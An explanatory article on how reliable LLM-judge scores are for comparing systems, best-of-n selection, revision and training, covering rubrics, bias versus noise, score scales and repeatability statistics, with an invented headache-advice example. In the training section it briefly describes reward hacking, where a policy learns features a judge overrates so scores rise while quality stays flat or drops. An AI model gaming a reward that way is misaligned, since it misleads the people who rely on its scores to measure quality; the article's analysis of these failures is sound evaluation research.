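# Language-model judge scores as a signal for selecting and training open-ended outputs, and how reliable they are

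## What a judge score is and what it is used for

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate text, usually text written by another language model. The result is often a single numerical score. Developers use these scores to compare systems, choose among drafts and train new models, especially for writing that has no answer key, such as essays, stories, advice, and medical and scientific explanations.

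Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "I get a headache most afternoons at work. What should I do?" The model behind the chatbot writes three drafts before the user sees anything.

- Draft A: "Drink some water, rest your eyes every half hour and note down when the headaches start. If they get worse or wake you at night, see a doctor."
- Draft B is much longer. It covers water, posture, screen glare and caffeine, gives the advice about water twice in different words, and assures the user that afternoon headaches are never serious.
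- Draft C: "Headaches can have many causes, so it is hard to say what is behind yours."

The developer's software sends each draft to a second model, with an instruction much like the one in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The published instruction is to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then give a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 10. The second model gives draft A a 6, B an 8 and C a 5. The software shows the user draft B because it scored highest, so the user reads that afternoon headaches are never serious.

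### Judges, policies and rubrics

The second model is the judge, also called a "critic" or "LLM-as-a-judge". The model that wrote the drafts is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the model whose outputs someone scores, selects or trains on. Each of the three numbers is a pointwise score, because the judge read one draft at a time. The developer could instead have asked for pairwise judgments, in which the judge reads two drafts and picks the better one.

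In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drafts, so three drafts make three pairs and sixteen make 120. Pointwise scoring needs only one call per draft, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss small differences between drafts, and that absolute scores probably change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, also mention a listwise format, in which the judge takes a whole set of drafts at once.

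A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, against which the judge scores a draft. It narrows the meaning of broad terms like "helpfulness" and "depth". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the task. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade, an analytic rubric gives a separate mark for each dimension, such as accuracy or clarity, and an atomic rubric gives a series of yes-or-no answers.

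Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the yes-or-no answers into a number by adding up the weights of the criteria that a draft meets and dividing by the total weight:

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the draft meets it and 0 if not. They set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a "pitfall", which they phrase so that avoiding the error earns the points. A rubric for the headache question might contain one of each: the answer says when to see a doctor (essential), suggests something safe to try (important), mentions caffeine (optional) and avoids false reassurance (pitfall). Draft A earns 2.6 of the 2.9 possible points, or 0.90, and Draft B earns 1.0, or 0.34. The rubric reverses the order of the two drafts, but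 the judge can still be wrong about whether a draft meets any given criterion.

### Why open-ended text needs a judge

This problem often doesn't arise in mathematics and code, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run the code against test cases, and return 1 or 0. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gunjal and colleagues point out that it amounts to using a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

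Nothing similar exists for the headache question, where two excellent answers may have almost no words in common. Older automatic measures count the overlap between a text and a human-written reference, and they match human opinion poorly. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these measures on news summaries that people had rated. ROUGE-L, a standard overlap measure, had an average rank correlation of 0.165 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The paper's own method, which prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 with criteria and evaluation steps, reached 0.514.

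Human evaluation of open-ended text gives high-quality judgments but is expensive and hard to scale, which is why language-model judges have spread, according to *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites studies in which a simple rubric-based judge was orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than non-expert human graders.

The low cost of a judge matters little if its verdicts differ from people's. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time, while the experts matched each other 81% of the time. Random verdicts would match half the time. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. GPT-4 still agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, but the experts disagreed more than a third of the time.

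### Four uses, in order of pressure

The same judge score can be used in procedures that differ in how hard they search for high-scoring outputs. The harder the search, the more an error in the score matters.

Comparing systems by their average scores is the use that depends least on each score being accurate. MT-Bench, a test set built by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-part questions. A judge scores the answer to each part, and a system's result is the mean of the 160 scores: 8.99 for GPT-4, 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 6.39 for Vicuna-13B, an open model. One inaccurate score hardly changes the mean. Errors that mostly go in one direction do change it, but a developer can sometimes correct for them, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows for judges that mark answers right or wrong. If a judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, a system that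 is right half the time will appear to be right 60% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). A developer who has estimated both error rates from a human-labelled sample can work back from 60% to 50%. This corrects the average but does not identify which answers the judge got wrong.

The developer in the headache case is using best-of-n selection, which means generating n drafts for one prompt (here, three) and keeping the one with the highest score. Only the order of the drafts within that prompt matters, and taking the maximum favours drafts whose scores are too high. A judge can therefore look good overall and still pick badly. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) cites work by Landesberg in which a judge's overall agreement with people mispredicted the quality of best-of-n selection.

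A developer can also have a model revise a draft repeatedly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop that uses written criticism instead of scores, in which a model writes an answer, criticises it against a written principle, rewrites it to address the criticism, and repeats the process with another principle. In the scored version, the software requests revisions until the score stops rising or passes a threshold. Unlike best-of-n, which only chooses among existing drafts, revision produces new text in response to the judge's feedback, so the draft moves toward whatever the judge rewards.

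Training optimizes for judge scores more heavily than other uses do. Gunjal and colleagues had a policy write 16 answers to each prompt, had a judge score every answer, and updated the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One pass over their roughly 20,000 medical prompts therefore takes about 320,000 scores. In one of their baselines, the entire reward was the judge's 1-to-10 rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the judge overrates some feature of an answer, the policy can learn to include that feature in every later answer. The score then rises while quality stays the same or drops, which researchers call reward hacking.

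The most demanding of these uses, as a reward in training, dates from 2022. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, asked a model which of two answers better fitted a written principle, trained a separate preference model on its choices, and used that second model's scores as the reward. People labelled answers for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. In 2023, G-Eval and MT-Bench turned prompted judges into a general method of evaluation. In the G-Eval paper, Liu and colleagues warned that models might reinforce their own habits if developers used such scores as a reward. From 2025, work such as *Rubrics as Rewards* gave each prompt its own rubric and used the judge's score directly in training. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the paper's best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a plain rating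 from 1 to 10.

### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three terms:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Because the headache case is invented, all three can be filled in.

| Draft | True quality | Bias | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
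| A | 7 | 0 | −1 | 6 |
| B | 5 | +3 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 0 | +1 | 5 |

True quality is the score the draft deserves, which in this example might be the average grade from a large panel of doctors. Nobody observes it directly outside invented cases, and it has no fixed value until someone decides what "quality" means. The extra points for B's length and confidence are bias if the developer cares about safe advice, but some of them count as true quality if the developer wants thorough coverage.

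Noise is the part of the score that changes when the same judge scores the same draft again. It arises largely because language models choose their words partly at random. In the table, noise has shrunk the gap between A and C from three points to one, and on another run C might have scored higher. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored answers to 29 questions over 50 trials, and 44.7% of the variance in their pointwise scores was noise. A single 8 against a single 9 is therefore weak evidence that one answer is better. The study attributes the other 55.3% to real differences in quality, but that share also includes any bias that stays the same from one trial to the next.

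Averaging repeated scores reduces noise but not bias, which is a systematic error that recurs on every run. If the developer averaged many scores for each draft, the means would approach 7 for A, 8 for B and 4 for C. Draft B would still win because three of its points come from bias.

Zhu measured bias in a real judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, by building short science answers from known pieces, so that the correct verdict on every checklist item was certain. The judge credited answers with 10.4% of the items they lacked and denied them only 0.1% of the items they contained. Its totals were 0.46 points too high on a ten-item checklist. This is an error in severity, meaning how harsh the judge is on average, whatever the draft. If severity shifts every draft's score equally, it doesn't change which draft is chosen. For example, B would still come first if every score in the table were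 one point lower. But severity matters a great deal under a rule such as "publish anything that scores 8 or more".

Whether an effect counts as bias or noise depends on what changes between repeated scorings. Suppose one phrasing of the judge's instruction favours long answers. The effect is bias if a developer rescores the drafts a hundred times with that phrasing, but it becomes noise, which averaging can partly remove, if the developer changes the phrasing on every run. The sum is also slightly idealised, because most judges report whole numbers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats quality plus noise as a continuous impression, which a series of cut points then turns into an integer.

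### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a judge scores the same draft. Validity is how closely the score tracks the quality it is meant to measure. Drawing on social-science measurement theory, Chehbouni and colleagues link random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. *LLJ Cards* (2026) adds that researchers first have to define the concept they want to measure, because a score is valid only in relation to that definition.

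A judge that always answers 7 is perfectly reliable, in the sense that it repeats itself, but its scores are useless for selection and training. It gives all three headache drafts a 7 every time, which happens to be the correct score for draft A. Its scores can't be used to choose between the drafts or to compare systems, since every system gets the same average, and they give a policy nothing to learn from.

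In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose two measurements that expose a constant judge, one that always gives the same verdict. The first is the rate at which a judge's verdict stays the same after harmless edits, such as a change of layout. The second is the rate at which its verdict changes after edits that change the correct verdict. A constant judge gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second. They tested seven real judges on whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. With the judges set to a comparable level of stability, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of edits that changed the correct verdict.

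High repeatability can also hide other faults. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts, but they had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. Their win rates for one position were 19 and 12.5 percentage points from an even split. All runs used temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in a model's choice of words, so some of the repeatability came from the set-up.

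The size of a reliability coefficient may have little to do with the judge. Zhu computed a common coefficient that measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations that held the judge's error rate fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. When the answers are about equally good, any judge has little real difference to detect consistently.

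Agreement among several judges does not prove that their scores are valid either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three judge models rated how comprehensive a piece of legal reasoning was. Their agreement with one another was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.09 among three human annotators. But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average of the human scores (0.16 to 0.33). The study concludes that the models share a pattern of their own. That is plausible, but the annotators barely agreed with one another, so their average is an unreliable standard, which probably explains some of the low correlation.

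## How a judge arrives at a number, and what the scale does to it

### From the prompt to the score

A pointwise score starts with a prompt that contains the user's question, the draft and an instruction. The instruction can be short. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) told the judge to evaluate an answer for correctness, completeness and quality, and to return only a number between a stated minimum and maximum. Liu and colleagues wrote a longer prompt for G-Eval. It described the task, defined one criterion (such as coherence, scored from 1 to 5), listed evaluation steps, and ended with a form for the judge's score. The judge model had written the steps itself from the task description and the criterion. Removing them lowered G-Eval's correlation with human ratings only slightly, from 0.514 to 0.500.

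The judge then writes its reply one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. If the prompt asks for a score alone, the score is the first token. If it asks for reasoning first, the score comes after the explanation and therefore depends on it.

Finally, software has to find the score in the reply, which is harder when the reasoning contains other digits, as in "Step 2". The parser in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, looks for "Score:" and takes the first digit from 1 to 5 after it. If that label is missing, it looks for a digit soon after the word "score" or "rating". A manual check of 300 replies found no mistakes. When a reply contains no usable answer, the software in *ReGround*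 (2026) repeats the call a fixed number of times and then marks the item as failed.

### The most likely number or a weighted average

The simplest way to read a score is to take the most likely number and ignore the rest. Liu and colleagues saw two problems with this. One number, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale, often dominates, and models mostly return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many drafts tie. G-Eval therefore multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results:

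score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

Suppose a judge scores the three headache drafts on this scale, with these invented probabilities:

| Draft | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 4 | 2.90 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 2.55 |

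Ranking by the most likely score puts B first and leaves A and C tied. Ranking by the weighted average puts A first, because the average includes the 25% chance that the judge would give B a 1. As *TrustJudge* (2025) argues, keeping only the most likely score discards information about the rest of the distribution.

The original evidence for weighting was mixed. Weighting raised GPT-3.5's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401, but GPT-4's only from 0.502 to 0.514. On Kendall's tau, a different rank correlation, GPT-4 did better without weighting (0.446 against 0.418). Liu and colleagues attribute this to tied scores, which inflate tau.

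*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports a broader test. Four judges had to identify the better of two answers, and the weighted average was more accurate than the most likely number in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt format and test set. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without reasoning, using the weighted average raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the RewardBench test set from 84.0% to 88.0%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Most of the gain came from pairs that had tied on the most likely number.

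Reasoning before the score reduced this advantage, because once a judge has argued for a 4, it assigns nearly all the probability to 4, and the weighted average is close to the most likely number. For GPT-4o's separate scores, reasoning cut the average spread of the distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. Leaving out the reasoning improved the weighted average by 6.5 percentage points across the four judges, but by only 0.6 for GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024, and Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per format, so the result is weak evidence against reasoning in current judges.

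A smaller study also supports weighting. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) scored companies' climate disclosures, and its weighted scores separated "A-List" companies from the others better than the number the judge wrote.

### Where the weighted average goes wrong

Weighting needs token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. GPT-4 did not provide them when Liu and colleagues ran their tests, so they sampled 20 scores per summary and averaged them. This estimates the same quantity but takes more computation and adds some noise. For draft A in the table, an average of 20 samples would have a standard error of about 0.15 points.

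When the probabilities are available and the judge gives no reasoning, weighting takes little compute. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) gets each score from the probabilities of four rating tokens, using a single pass through the judge and generating no text. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) accepts only judges that expose probabilities for the first token, represent every score as a single token and can run without a reasoning mode. The judge must also return enough of the distribution to separate a real refusal from a reply in which a score is still recoverable.

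The requirement that each score be a single token is easy to miss. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, that wrote scores from 0 to 100 one digit at a time. A weighted average over its first token would have read 85 as 8, and every answer would have failed the study's minimum score for coherence, with no error message. The researchers caught this in a check before the main run and switched to constrained decoding, which forces the reply into a fixed format. The scores then parsed correctly, but they were round numbers.

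Token probabilities are also a poor guide to how often a judge is right. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared them with outcomes on 490 pairs of answers. When the judge put more than 80% probability on the first answer (98% on average), that answer was better only 61% of the time. The average error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 when the judge was asked to state a probability in words. The test used pairwise judgments, but if pointwise probabilities are as extreme, a weighted average will usually be close to the most likely number and add little.

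A judge may also favour certain numbers whatever the draft, and a weighted average keeps that bias. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured the bias by asking judges for random numbers on the scoring scale. Before taking the weighted average, they lowered the probabilities of the numbers that came up too often and raised the others. With five small open models, the version that included the task description raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.344 to 0.380 for summary coherence, but only from 0.130 to 0.138 for the helpfulness of chatbot answers. The correction also needs some human-scored examples to set its strength.

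More capable judges may not give much more accurate absolute scores either. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), general-purpose judges ranging from Anthropic's small Haiku model to its larger Opus model with reasoning all had a rank correlation of 0.43 to 0.44 with human ratings of helpfulness. Noise in the human ratings probably explains part of this ceiling but may not explain all of it, because six specialised decision models scored higher, up to 0.498, although the confidence intervals overlap.

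### Adding up a rubric

The rubric formula from Gunjal and colleagues in the previous section used only positive weights. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric scoring, also allow negative weights, which subtract points when a draft makes a named error:

score = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (sum of the positive weights)

The symbols mean the same as before, so a criterion with a negative weight counts only when the judge finds the error. The software sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. Here is a four-criterion rubric for the headache question, with verdicts that are all correct:

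| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to see a doctor | +3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests something safe to try | +2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions caffeine | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives false reassurance | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | 5/6 = 0.83 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0/6 = 0 |

The choice between penalties and positive weights matters most for weak answers. Draft C offers no advice and scores 0 here. Under the earlier rubric, which gave 0.9 points for avoiding false reassurance, it would have scored 0.31, almost the same as B's 0.34. Negative weights can also hide differences between weak answers. If the penalty for false reassurance were 4 points instead of 2, B's total would be −1, which the software would raise to 0, the same score as C's.

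When a rubric contains only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls with each error. Rao and Callison-Burch also let the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the developer decides how that answer affects the score. If the judge could not assess the criterion about seeing a doctor, draft A would score 2/3 with that criterion skipped, or 2/6 with it counted as unmet.

A single wrong verdict can change the total score substantially. If the judge missed the false reassurance in B, B's score would rise from 0.17 to 0.50. A policy in training can learn to exploit such errors. A longer rubric also makes at least one error more likely. If a judge is right on 90% of criteria and its errors are independent, it gets every verdict right on a ten-criterion rubric for only about 35% of drafts.

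### How often judges get a single criterion right

Judges make many errors on short texts. Rao and Callison-Burch had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check students' chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria that human graders had already applied. It was right on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. A much older and smaller model that other researchers had trained for this task reached 86.8%.

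On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion. For four graded criteria, such as helpfulness, it matched exactly 38–58% of the time and was within one step 85–93% of the time. The yes-or-no format may be easier, but factual accuracy was the only criterion that used it, and may itself be easier to judge.

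Agent tasks are harder to check because the evidence can be anywhere in a long record of the model's actions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 2,458 yes-or-no criteria with human labels. The material judged included research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents, which averaged about 49,400. In one example, a coding agent had hidden instructions not to reveal passwords and not to mention that rule. The agent refused to share a key but told the user about the rule. When asked whether the agent had kept its instructions hidden, the judge cited the refusal and wrongly answered yes.

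The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so a judge that marks every criterion as met scores 50%. The best judge for research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 94.7%, and the best for coding records, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%. Human annotators scored 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding records against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as people. Llama 3.1 8B was near chance on research reports, at 51.6%. Accuracy in ordinary use is probably lower, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

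Some judges accepted partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion, and others added requirements that the criterion did not contain. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records but more lenient on research reports. Putting several criteria in one call saved money with little loss of accuracy on research reports. On coding records, every judge tested lost accuracy once a call held four or five criteria, often by more than ten percentage points. Majority voting over repeated verdicts helped, mostly within the first three to five votes. After that, the remaining errors were ones the judge made consistently.

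### The same answers on thirteen scales

If a judge formed a fixed opinion of each draft and then converted it to the requested scale, the choice of scale would hardly matter. In November 2026, Kim and colleagues tested this by keeping the answers, criteria, judge and the rest of the prompt the same and changing only the minimum and maximum score. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers and scored them on thirteen ranges. The researchers converted every score to a common 0–100 scale:

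normalised score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The table shows six of the ranges, with results for Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and WritingBench, a set of writing tasks.

| Range | Arena-Hard mean | WritingBench mean | WritingBench scores more than 10 points from the 0–5 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 89.9 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 84.5 | 9.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 85.9 | 14.1% |
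| −5 to 2 | 98.0 | 91.3 | 20.0% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 79.6 | 38.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 79.9 | 42.7% |

Changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the WritingBench mean by 5.4 points, so the effect is not limited to unusual scales such as 0.74–1.48. Across the twelve other ranges, scores differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points in 19.9% of cases on judgment-heavy tasks and 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. The two groups are not cleanly divided. Arena-Hard counts as judgment-heavy but had a rate of only 9.9%, while the highest rate in that group, 26.0%, came from IFEval, a test of explicit instructions. Without IFEval, the average for judgment-heavy tasks would still be 17.9%.

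These percentages probably overstate the effect of the scale. Kim and colleagues give no comparable figure for scoring the same answers twice on the 0–5 scale, so some of the differences may be noise. Rounding may add more, because if the judge uses only whole numbers, neighbouring scores on the 0–5 scale are 20 points apart after conversion. A draft that gets 88 on the 100-point scale must then get a converted score of either 80 or 100.

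The largest distortions came from the top of the range. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently because 7 is a familiar round number, but 7.0 converts to only 80 points out of 100. After conversion, 81.5% of scores on this scale were more than 10 points away from those on a 0–100 scale, compared with 16.0% for an equally wide scale from 6.0 to 7.0. An odd maximum did little harm when it was close to a round number. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, for example, a score of 2.0 still converts to about 95.

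Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. Listing every permitted score helped somewhat, and telling the judge to give the maximum to a perfect answer helped more. With the second change, the share of mathematics scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that differed by more than 10 points from the 0–5 result fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. The instruction probably works better in mathematics because an answer there can be clearly perfect, while an essay or advice rarely is.

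The researchers also compared seventeen judges, but only on two ranges (0–5 and 0.74–1.48) and only on science and mathematics questions with known answers. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models were usually more stable, though in the Qwen3 family the smallest of the three models tested was the most stable.

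Changing the score range affected rankings of whole systems much less than individual scores. GPT-5-mini ranked eight answer-writing models in the same order on all six ranges tested, for both Arena-Hard and a mathematics set. Even an unusual range should therefore matter little to a developer who compares systems on one fixed scale. Those rankings are based on average scores over hundreds of answers, so they don't show whether the order of several drafts for one prompt is equally stable.

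### Which scale agrees best with people

Kim and colleagues used 0–5 as their reference scale because it is conventional, and did not test whether its scores were closer to human ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues had tested this in January 2026, in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales, and the researchers compared each item's average human score with its average model score.

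The intraclass correlation measures absolute agreement between model and human scores, and its maximum is 1. If the models always score two points higher than people, an ordinary correlation can still be perfect, but the intraclass correlation falls.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
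| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but only slightly better than 0–100. On MT-Bench, the closest of these benchmarks to open-ended chatbot use, 0–10 did best. Each benchmark's row is based on only 25 items. Single judges agreed with people less than the panel of six did, and the best single judge, GPT-4o, reached 0.816 on the 0–5 scale.

The 0–10 scale's weakness may be partly due to the human raters. They agreed with one another slightly less on 0–10 than on the other two scales, while the models agreed slightly more. The drop was mostly among the six men, whose agreement with one another was 0.836 on 0–10 and about 0.90 on the other scales. The six women were almost equally consistent on all three. With twelve different raters, 0–10 might not come last.

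Both studies found that scores from different scales are not interchangeable even after conversion to a common range, and that the problem is usually worse for open-ended text. Li and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with itself across three scales. Average agreement was 0.958 on moral-choice questions but 0.740 on MT-Bench, where the least consistent judge, Mistral 7B, scored 0.479. A threshold such as "publish anything above 80%" therefore needs retesting whenever the scale changes.

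Only the January study supports 0–5 as the best default, and its raters could give fractions such as 3.5, so the result supports the range from 0 to 5 rather than a choice of six whole numbers. This distinction matters for good drafts because Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gave the full 5 points in 78.9% of cases across six of their test sets, so its scores do little to distinguish one strong answer from another.

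## How far repeated scores agree with each other and with people

### Measuring repeatability

Even on a fixed scale, a judge can give the same draft a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next. To measure test–retest reliability, a developer keeps the draft, the prompt and the judge the same, asks for the score again and compares the results. Suppose the judge scores the three headache drafts twice:

| Draft | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean |
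|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The usual statistic for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which the previous section used to compare judges with people. Applied to repeated runs, it is the share of the variance that comes from differences between drafts:

ICC = variance between drafts / (variance between drafts + noise variance)

The two scores have a variance of 2 for draft A, 0 for B and 2 for C, so the noise variance averages 1.33. The three means have a variance of 4.33, but this includes half of the noise variance (0.67), so the variance between drafts is 3.67. The ICC is 3.67 / (3.67 + 1.33), or 0.73.

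Some of that 0.73 comes from bias, because the ICC counts any recurring difference as real. Three of B's eight points in the first section's table were bias. Without them, B would score 5 both times, and the ICC would fall to 0.56 even though the noise would be the same.

Verdicts such as "the first answer is better" need a different statistic. Cohen's kappa takes the observed agreement and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

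kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person compare 100 pairs of answers and agree on 80. If each picks the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60. Kappa drops to 0.38 if each picks the first answer 80% of the time, because chance agreement rises to 0.68 (0.8² + 0.2²). Kappa can also measure agreement between two runs of the same judge.

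### Why temperature 0 is not enough

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical calculations would give identical scores. But a provider's servers process many requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. The resulting tiny differences can change which token is picked when two are almost equally probable, and every later token depends on that choice.

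A judge's scores often vary little between runs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same answers three times at temperature 0 and gave 94% of them the same score every time, with an intraclass correlation of 0.977. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese exam essays three times each at temperature 0.7, then retested 11 of the judges on some of the essays at temperature 0. The lower temperature removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge.

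Repeated scores can be identical even when the judge is uncertain. At temperature 0, draft B in the previous section's table of probabilities would get a 4 every time, even though the judge assigns a 25% probability to a score of 1.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove bias either. In Sunkavalli's test, it changed each judge's average score by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale, so harsh judges remained harsh. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, agreement between two judges was only 0.627 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

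### Fifty runs per question

*The Coin Flip Judge?*, published in June 2026, repeated each judgment far more often. It used 29 questions, each with two strong answers. Its judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, ran at temperature 1. They scored each answer on its own 50 times and compared each pair 50 times.

The pointwise scores had an ICC of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on the 1-to-10 scale, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points for a single score and ±1.7 points for the difference between two single scores. The mean gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

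As Zhu's simulations would predict, these ICCs are low partly because the answers were so alike, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. If the noise were the same but the answers' underlying scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the ICC would be 0.92. The low figures are probably the better guide for best-of-n, because one policy writes all the drafts and many are about equally good.

In the pairwise trials, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. Most of the instability came from a few questions. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions. The highest rate was 56%, which was possible because a judge could also declare a tie. Two single runs disagree with each other more often than a single run disagrees with the majority. If 20% of verdicts on a question go against the majority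 and there are no ties, two runs will disagree 32% of the time.

At temperature 0, the average rate of changed verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The study attributes the remaining changes to batching and rounding. But the software presented the two answers in random order, which probably caused some of the changes.

Repeated voting made the verdicts more consistent. A majority of 11 votes matched the 50-vote majority 95% of the time on average, although the 15 least stable questions needed 15 votes to reach 90%. The 50-vote majority is the judge's own verdict, so these figures measure how quickly that verdict settles, not whether it is right. Even with 50 votes each, the two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions.

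### Stable judges that disagree with people

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small, locally run judges with nine human raters. A version of GPT-2, a very small and old model, generated 300 answers to 100 questions. The raters scored each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times with a single rubric.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
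| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human average, all answers | 0.275 | 0.340 |
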